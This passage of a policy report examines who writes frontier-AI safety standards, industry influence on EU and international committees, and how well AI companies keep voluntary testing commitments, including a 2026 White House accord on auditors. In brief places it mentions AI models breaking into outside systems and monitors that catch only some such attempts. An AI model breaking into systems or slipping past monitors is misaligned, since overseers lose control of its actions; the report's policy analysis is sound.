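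SC 42 could decide to allow such references, and could cite the latest version of an outside document instead of a particular edition. The technical requirements would then keep up with the field, but whoever edited the document could change them without a vote by the countries that had approved the standard. One government would control part of an international standard if the editor were NIST, and the companies would if it were the Frontier Model Forum. The committee could reduce this risk by reviewing each new version before it took effect, but this would slow down updates.

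Documents that are quicker to produce than formal standards can still be slow. Comments on AI 800-2 closed eight months ago, and the January draft still appears to be the latest version. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown about fivefold in those eight months.

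## Who sits on the committees and whose view prevails

Writing a standard takes years, so people have more say if an employer pays them to attend every meeting. In Europe, it is hard to find out who those people are. The standards for the EU's AI Act come from Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that publish no list of the committee's members. Under their code of conduct, participants who pass on anything that isn't in the official minutes must not reveal who else took part or who those people work for.

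JTC 21 mainly deals with "high-risk" uses of AI in places such as schools, workplaces and courts, so its work only partly concerns frontier models. But outsiders have studied its membership in more detail than that of most AI committees.

### Two counts that disagree

The first count of people linked to JTC 21 appeared in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then used posts and conference profiles to identify others linked to it, finding 143 people in total.

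| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Representatives of corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each. The study does not mention anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic.

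The sample left out many members. The European Commission put the total at more than 200 at the time, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at more than 300. If the true total was 300, companies and consultancies could have held between 26% of the places (if none of the 157 missing members worked for them) and 78% (if all did). Several insiders thought the list looked accurate. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias, but consultants looking for clients are probably more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work.

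The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. A trade union representative chairs the group that ran the questionnaire, so the group had no obvious reason to favor industry. But the Commission gave no exact figures or response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. In January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

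The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the first sample count as independents, companies have only 38% of the places and the two sources roughly agree. This explanation is a guess, because the Commission did not define "independents". Whether a consultant is independent depends on who pays them, and consultants on JTC 21 don't have to declare their clients publicly.

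National committees decide how their countries vote in JTC 21. Some publish their membership, which makes the figures on their makeup more reliable. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held over half of the 89 places on the British committee, while civil society had two. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. Industry also held more than half of the places on the French committee, and civil society held 4%.

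### From a seat to a say

A head count of committee members doesn't show how active each one is. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people really follow the work and at most five write the text. In a committee of 100, a company that employed two of those five would hold 2% of the seats but employ 40% of the people writing the text.

Large companies can also join the national body of each country where they have an office. One anonymous expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen employees of one company in different national delegations defend each other's comments. Microsoft staff regularly led at least three delegations. Leading a delegation gives a person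 a prominent part in the discussion, but it doesn't prove that they control the delegation's position, because the head has to present what the members agreed on.

Formal participants in the same process can also have different levels of access. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, without the other participants. The group and its partner LobbyControl later concluded that large technology firms had "structural advantages" in the drafting, as Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported. However, the chairs were mostly academics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, so the companies did not control the final wording.

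The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee edited both the standard and the corresponding European project. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. Other experts objected that it covered how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act is about product safety.

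In the international standard, "risk" meant risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could have weighed a danger to the public against its own lost profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's requirements on quality management, and JTC 21 agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

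The companies had the editor, the existing text and plenty of people on their side, and still did not get what they wanted. But the dispute delayed the European work by more than a year. Stopping the companies also required a public authority with the power to reject the result, and there is no such authority for voluntary guidance on frontier models.

### How influence works

Industry's influence begins with agenda-setting, the choice of which topics to discuss. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 about how industry influences American policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, more often than direct advocacy (13) or influence through academic research (10). The findings are informed opinions, and none of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting is also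 hard to document, because minutes don't record the tests that nobody proposed.

Companies' influence through first drafts is easier to trace. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that projects often start with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, and complying is cheaper for it if the standard stays close to that policy. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those international standards, and six worked for companies. The editors may have bent the text in their employers' favour. This is an inference, but the dispute over "risk" makes it plausible.

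*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical information, using 2,664 public comments that American agencies received about AI. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but they cited less evidence than any other kind of organisation. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

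These citation findings are good evidence against one version of the capture argument, but the information a committee on frontier testing most needs is often unpublished, such as how often a safeguard failed in internal tests or how a model behaved halfway through training. The developer has this information and can choose which parts to reveal. The study also did not measure what companies told officials in private or whether agencies followed the comments. Tran and colleagues cite separate research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

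Money matters mostly because it pays for people's time. Experts on European committees usually cover their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that consolidating feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job, and a participant from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to documents. Some of the corporate experts had been doing this work for 20 years. Delay therefore hurts participants with less money more. Some interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 so that the work would stay at the international level, but they had no proof.

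Companies also hire people from government. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. His move is documented, but it is much harder to establish whether such moves change a standard, and some simply transfer useful knowledge between government and industry.

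### When influence becomes capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as an outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This excludes cases where companies persuade a committee to drop a useless test, because the public isn't harmed, and cases where officials write a bad test on their own, because industry didn't influence them.

Most of the experts interviewed for one study did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. The interviews took place nearly three years ago, before most of the drafts and agreements that now shape testing. The interviewees also named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, so even experts would struggle to agree on whether a given outcome harmed the public.

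Birhane and colleagues are more alarmed and want the public to treat capture as an emergency. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 ways it can happen and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around the time of the AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Many of the instances were arguments, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation. A company can make that argument without getting its way, and sometimes the argument is correct. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their study is more useful as a list of things to check than as an estimate.

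To prove that companies captured a standard, an outsider would need some evidence that the committee rejected a safer version because companies asked it to. Finding the companies' methods in the standard would not be enough, since the committee may have thought them sensible.

Capture can also make a standard too strict. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes how established firms can gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that big firms present their own practices as best practice, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to follow them. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared weak rules more than overly strict ones. But a standard could have both problems if its paperwork were too expensive for all but large companies and its safety tests were easy enough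 for every large company to pass.

### The case for a room full of engineers

Companies belong on these committees mainly because they know things nobody else does, such as which tests their staff have found worthless. Without people who run models every day, a committee could write a mistake, such as a badly chosen output limit, into a standard and leave it there for years.

The Commission adds that companies are the main users of the standards. A standard they can't work out how to follow won't protect anybody. The Commission also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would bar every provider of AI systems from JTC 21. A committee that excluded most of the people who have red-teamed frontier models probably couldn't write a good standard for red teaming.

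Companies also don't all want the same thing. White and Larsson (2025) of Lund University, in their slides *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, describe standards as the product of conflict and compromise between interests, not one unified cause. If one developer proposes a test that its own models happen to do well on, its rivals have the knowledge to notice and a reason to object. The public pays nothing for this checking, and few outsiders could do it as well.

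Competing developers have much less reason to object to a weak test when it helps all of them. Suppose a thorough test for biological dangers would delay every developer's next model by two months. A shorter test would avoid the delay without putting any of them at a disadvantage, and the people who bear the extra risk are not on the committee. A developer might still argue for the longer test if it expects to pass when others fail, or if it fears that one company's disaster would ruin the whole industry.

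The international definition of risk is an example of this failure. The expert who sat on both committees said that nobody had challenged it in SC 42 until the European work began. The expert also said that lobbying by technology companies often kept international standards as recommendations, because requirements cost the industry a lot of money. This is one anonymous person's account, though the Commission independently confirmed the problem with the definition.

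### Who is missing

Civil society groups take part in Europe but have little influence. EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. All four follow JTC 21. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and conformity assessment, while the environmental one mostly monitors the AI work. None can vote, and they have no automatic place on the international committees where many of the texts originate.

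A standard may assume resources that smaller developers don't have. If every release requires a team of virologists and a month of attacks on the safeguards, a company with 30 employees can't comply without outside help. Lowering the requirement for small firms would be a mistake if their models are just as dangerous, so it makes more sense to share the cost of the tests.

Standards could also put developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, at a disadvantage. A standard might require a company to monitor how people use its model and to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. This is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but impossible once other people have copies. A committee made up mostly of closed developers could include such a requirement without meaning any harm. Open-weight developers have their own interests too. Wei and colleagues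 report that some companies tried to weaken the AI Act by defining its open-source exemption broadly.

Poorer countries play little part in the work on frontier models. Kenya is the only African country among the International Network's ten members, and none of the members is from Latin America or South Asia. This could affect what gets tested, since the Network found weaker safeguards in several languages, including Kiswahili, during its exercises. However, the Network can still test languages from countries that aren't members, as it did with Telugu without India's help.

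Chinese institutions have a say in general AI standards but very little in the groups most concerned with catastrophic misuse. All four people from Chinese companies in the JTC 21 sample worked for Huawei, but a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the international committee when Corporate Europe Observatory published its study. China has no place in either the Network or the Frontier Model Forum. If those groups agree on a test, the developers of some widely copied Chinese models will have had no part in it and may see no reason to use it.

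### A small club or a large one

Adding members would fill some of these gaps but slow the work down. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates three possible memberships on how quickly each could respond to change, how widely people would accept the result, and how much expertise each would have.

| Members | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
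|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Any country, as in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are judgements, and later events support them only in part. The Network is a small club, yet it took 20 months from its founding to publish its first best-practice document, slightly longer than the fastest formal track at ISO, although it also ran joint exercises in that time. The low rating for expertise in a global body is also debatable, since a larger committee can include all the experts from a smaller one. The bigger problem is that those experts would have to persuade many members who know less.

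The brief gives thresholds to the smallest group because its members have similar values and attitudes to risk, which would make agreement easier. But a threshold sets how much danger everybody else has to accept, including people in countries that had no say. Test methods seem better suited to a small group because outsiders can check whether they work. A small group could draft the methods quickly, and a larger one could then review them. There may be no good way to speed up agreement on thresholds. An agreement between the United States and China would take longer than one among allies, but it would cover many more of the models that matter.

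### Nuclear power and chemicals

American industries have written their own safety standards before, with very different results. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sets performance standards and inspects every plant with teams that include staff from other companies. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited it with much of the improvement in nuclear safety that followed.

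INPO graded the plants and told the industry's chief executives the results. Its criticism could have serious consequences. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, managers failed for years to fix problems that INPO had pointed out. The federal regulator shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives left.

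The American chemical industry adopted its programme, Responsible Care, in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the trade association promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but for years the programme required no outside audits and imposed no serious penalties on companies that broke the codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical firms and found the members were improving their environmental performance more slowly. The most likely explanation is that companies with poor records could join to improve their reputations while changing little. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

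Companies wrote the rules in both industries, so who wrote them cannot explain the difference. The nuclear companies had inspectors, a regulator that could close a plant, and insurers that considered INPO's findings. They also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Two cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, but the chemical programme lacked regular inspection and real penalties in its early years.

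Frontier AI has something in common with each industry. As in nuclear power, one company's disaster could bring restrictions on all of them. But the Frontier Model Forum does not inspect its members, and no American regulator licenses frontier models the way the nuclear regulator licenses plants. AI companies also compete more fiercely than the electricity companies did in the 1980s, when most electricity companies had regional monopolies and so lost little by showing each other how they ran their reactors.

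### Which remedies would help

The most obvious remedy is a balance rule, which limits how many seats any one interest can hold, but it is also the easiest to get around. The American committees already have such rules. If the limit covers only employees, a company can pay a consultant to take a seat, and if only five people write the text, the other seats may not matter. The rule would help more if it applied to editors and chairs, and if it counted everyone a company pays as one interest, whichever country they represent.

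Public funding for committee seats has a better record. The EU gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards for everything from toys to AI. The Frontier Model Forum has more than half as much for frontier AI alone. The Commission says EU funding covers most of the organisations' costs, but they still struggle with the length of the process and with international work. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in JTC 21's working groups, though they had not yet seen how the votes would go. For frontier testing, the money would have to pay for scarce technical staff as well as travel.

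Disclosing experts' interests would cost much less. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the names of consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations, that drafts and minutes are not yet part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The last point may be fair for drafts, because these bodies live partly by selling standards, but it is a weak reason for withholding who employs the experts. The Internet Engineering Task Force does much of its work on public mailing lists, so secrecy isn't essential to writing technical standards.

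In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked what legal means the Commission had to make the standard-setting process more open. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviewed the standards properly, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. These are only suggestions, so the membership of JTC 21 could remain confidential.

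Unlike a list of names, published dissents would show regulators at once which parts of a standard to examine. A minority of experts who thought a test too weak could attach a page to the standard with their reasons and preferred wording. Members might use dissents to grandstand, or be less willing to compromise if they could publish their objections, but a length limit and a requirement to propose alternative text would reduce both problems. If SC 42 had published dissents, an objection to its definition of risk could have reached European officials years earlier, provided the committee had included someone to raise it.

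Some decisions should probably not go to a committee. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes checking that new EU laws do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. For frontier AI, engineers could decide how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, while elected governments decided how much help is too much. The two decisions can't always be fully separated, because the choice of measurement affects what a threshold means. But dividing them this way would keep the most political question away from the people with the most to gain from the answer.

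All of this depends on governments having people who can tell a good test from a bad one, but private companies pay more. Each way of closing the gap has drawbacks. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel notes that lending staff between industry and government builds expertise but raises the same worries as the revolving door. In February 2025, the Commission had about a dozen officials review every JTC 21 draft. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with funding from outside the industry.

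## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Nobody can force a company to keep a voluntary promise, but outsiders can sometimes check whether it did. Since 2023, large AI developers have made four sets of promises about testing. Researchers have scored the public evidence on the first two, and the newest has deadlines starting this month.

A company can publish a safety policy and ignore it, or follow it and still run poor tests. Most of the available data is about whether companies have published policies, because that is easiest for outsiders to see.

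### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. They also promised to publish safety evaluations, share information about dangerous capabilities, and join a forum that develops shared safety standards. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. These companies are keeping one of their promises by taking part in forums and consortia.

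The first version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company had no obligations for a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it tests for severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't do this.

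The two New Delhi commitments of February 2026 require much less, and neither commits a company to test for dangerous capabilities. One is to share anonymised statistics about how people use AI. The other is to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures, which addresses a real weakness, since the International Network had found that safeguards often work less well outside English.

### Scoring the White House commitments

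In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a company one point for each indicator that a document showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average was 53%.

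The results on testing and standards were more uneven than the average suggests.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Join a forum on shared standards | 16 |
| Red-team models with outside experts | 8 |
| Red-team models internally | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |

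All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the consortium set up by NIST's AI safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the last two points, which were for showing that a model had undergone thorough tests.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required it to publish anything. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI got credit for external but not internal red-teaming. They may well have attacked their own models first and not written about it. Companies also have good reasons to keep some information private, such as how they protect a model's weights from theft.

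Some companies also got credit for a promise that didn't apply to them. Four of the 30 indicators were about labelling AI-generated images and sound, and companies that made no image or sound models got full marks on them. This added about 13 percentage points to the scores of half the companies.

The study also gives two conflicting averages, 17% and 23%, for the security of model weights, the worst-scoring commitment in its summary. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is among the companies with no points in the text but has all three in the table of scores. Without Palantir's points, the companies have 8 of a possible 48, or 17%, and with them they have 11, or 23%. Both figures are poor, but the error shows that these percentages depend on many small judgements. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of them. Since points and zeros were almost equally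 common, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may have helped, but the members are also among the largest developers, with more models to test and more staff to write about them. The study can't separate the effect of membership from the effect of size.

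Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. Anthropic already has a web page that lists each of its commitments alongside what it has done. The page makes the company's claims easier to check, though it is still Anthropic's own account.

### Who has published a safety framework

Twenty companies have now signed the Seoul commitments, including four that joined after the summit. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 have published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still gave that figure in June 2026.

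METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are harder to classify because IBM summarised how it already governs AI but gave no plan for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The share of signatories that kept the easiest part of the promise, publishing a policy, is 60% if neither counts and 70% if both do. These figures exclude companies that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

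Stelling and colleagues assessed the commitments in the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), giving firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company finds risks, measures them, reduces them and supervises the people responsible.

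Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. Eight companies appear in both this study and the one on the White House commitments.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

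The two studies rank the companies similarly but give them very different scores. One scores whether there is some public evidence that a company did what it said, and the other scores how closely a document resembles good practice in mature industries. A company could truthfully cite 83% or 33%, so readers need to know the rubric to interpret either score.

The framework scores are low partly because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, judged the frameworks against its own proposed method of risk management. SaferAI calls this method aspirational, and nuclear engineers have had decades longer to develop theirs. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, so another assessor should probably check that score.

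A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already promised. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on using internal auditors. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would give them a reason to lower their standards if a competitor did.

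### Whether they follow it

xAI is the clearest example of the difference between having a policy and following it. The company's draft framework contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests were above the limits in the draft. The final framework came out in August without them. Grok 4 also came out without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its tests, although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing its evaluation results. In SaferAI's study, xAI's framework still scored about as well as Google DeepMind's on identifying risks.

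The limits were only in a draft, so exceeding them didn't strictly break a promise. But the case shows how easily a company can change a limit when a new model is already above it. Outsiders noticed only because xAI had published the draft.

Other companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes for good reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from version 3.0 (February 2026) onwards. Policies need revision to stay useful, but anyone checking a release against one has to find out which version applied that day. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. A published list of changes, with the reason for each, would help outsiders tell improvements from weakened commitments.

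Evidence about conduct inside a company usually comes from leaks or accidents. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had disregarded staff warnings about security months before its models broke into outside systems. Good conduct can be just as hard to see. The British tests of GPT-5 are evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to involve outside experts, but the public knows about them mainly because OpenAI and the testers chose to describe them.

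This selection makes it impossible to calculate an overall compliance rate. A company with strong internal practices may write little about them, and one that breaks its own rules is unlikely to announce it. SaferAI concludes that outsiders can't tell these two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

### Whether the tests were any good

A company may run every test it promised but describe the tests too vaguely for anyone to judge them. STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist meant to prevent this. Its first version, published in August 2025, covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. Experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society advised on it. It is a best-practice document because no standards body has voted on it.

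In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. All three had helped to write STREAM. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time.

| Report | Useful details it included | Important details it left out |
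|---|---|---|
| o3 | Human scores on a virology test; a clear account of how OpenAI changed another test | What the choice of an easier version of the virology test meant for the result |
| Claude 4 | Human scores on the virology test; thresholds for individual tests | An example from a private test about biological weapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores for comparison |

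Counting criteria that were only partly met, Google's report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any single test, and Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

Some of the omissions could change a reader's view of the danger. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was capable enough to cause concern. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model.

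On the same test, the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an early version in which the model picks one correct answer from several. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, so the easier version probably hid a real improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI could not have known about the recommendation, which came out after its report, but it could have warned readers about the effect of the easier format.

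Anthropic's private test had 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example question, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure. The test is also so short that a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points either side, even if the questions are independent.

None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because a company that doesn't say beforehand what would count as dangerous can interpret almost any set of scores as acceptable.

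The three reports predate STREAM, so the companies didn't break a promise to follow it. The reports are also about a year and a half old, and the researchers thought reports were becoming more detailed over time. Much of the missing information would have been easy to add. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, so companies could improve by copying one another.

### The White House accord

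The latest promises respond to the lack of outside checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in more recent government statements). Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

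Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company is to:

1. set up internal controls that monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop them from breaking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
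3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the process and receive the reports.

The last three commitments address the weakest parts of many safety frameworks. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind at 12%, Meta at 15% and xAI at 16% on supervision. If these companies carry out the accord fully, they will have to do things they had barely mentioned in their own policies.

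The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to Duball the White House announced no way to enforce it. The government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the group has no statutory authority. It can call a meeting and embarrass a company that does nothing, but it cannot itself punish the company.

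At first the accord had no deadlines either. The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on these dates:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| By 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| By 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
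| By 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | If possible, have independent board members meet to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January, anyone will be able to ask a company whether it has hired an auditor. The commitment to a board meeting is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim to" hold one.

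Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the companies have not agreed when the auditors must complete their work, so a company could meet every deadline in the table without a completed audit. It can hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and its board can review compliance before the auditor has finished, or even started.

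### Who counts as an auditor

The accord doesn't specify who may do the audits, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. An audit firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to examine such a narrow set of risks that a favourable report means little. Two companies could both claim they kept the promise after audits of very different quality.

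Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would probably benefit from strict rules about who may carry them out, but the criticism is still sound. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the company they audit, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews.

It may also be hard to find all the necessary expertise in one organisation. Accounting and security firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, while research groups such as METR know how models misbehave. Desai argues that neither background alone qualifies someone to assess everything. A joint audit could combine the two, but there may not be enough specialists to examine six companies thoroughly at the same time. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

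Choosing the standard for the audit is harder still. The accord's test is whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of its models' attempts to break into other systems, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor was working as intended even though it missed the other half.

An outside standard could set the missing minimum, but none of the obvious candidates is ready. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance sets no minimum, and both INCITS 594202x and the Appia Foundation's criteria appear to be unfinished. Desai mentions a commercial scheme that combines SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This scheme could help customers who want to buy an agent, but it might not reveal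 whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon.

For now, the companies will apparently set their own minimum standards. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, FINRA, which can fine and expel members. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a government regulator supervises it under federal law. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have much less power.

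The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. After an accident, a company could cite a favourable audit as proof that it had been careful, even if the auditor had never examined the part that failed.

The companies could reduce this danger without waiting for a new standard. When a company hires an auditor, it could publish the auditor's name, any other business between them, the controls the auditor will examine and the date the audit will finish. It could also let the auditor say publicly whether the company withheld evidence or removed findings. METR has already obtained a similar right from Anthropic, so this is practical.

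### Whether promises lead to laws or delay them

Supporters of voluntary promises think the promises let companies try out procedures that lawmakers can later require. The history of safety frameworks supports this view. Companies invented the frameworks and committed to them internationally in Seoul, and California and the European Union have since included them in binding rules. Without existing frameworks to point to, legislators would have found it harder to argue that such a requirement was workable. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements its law to affect AI governance elsewhere.

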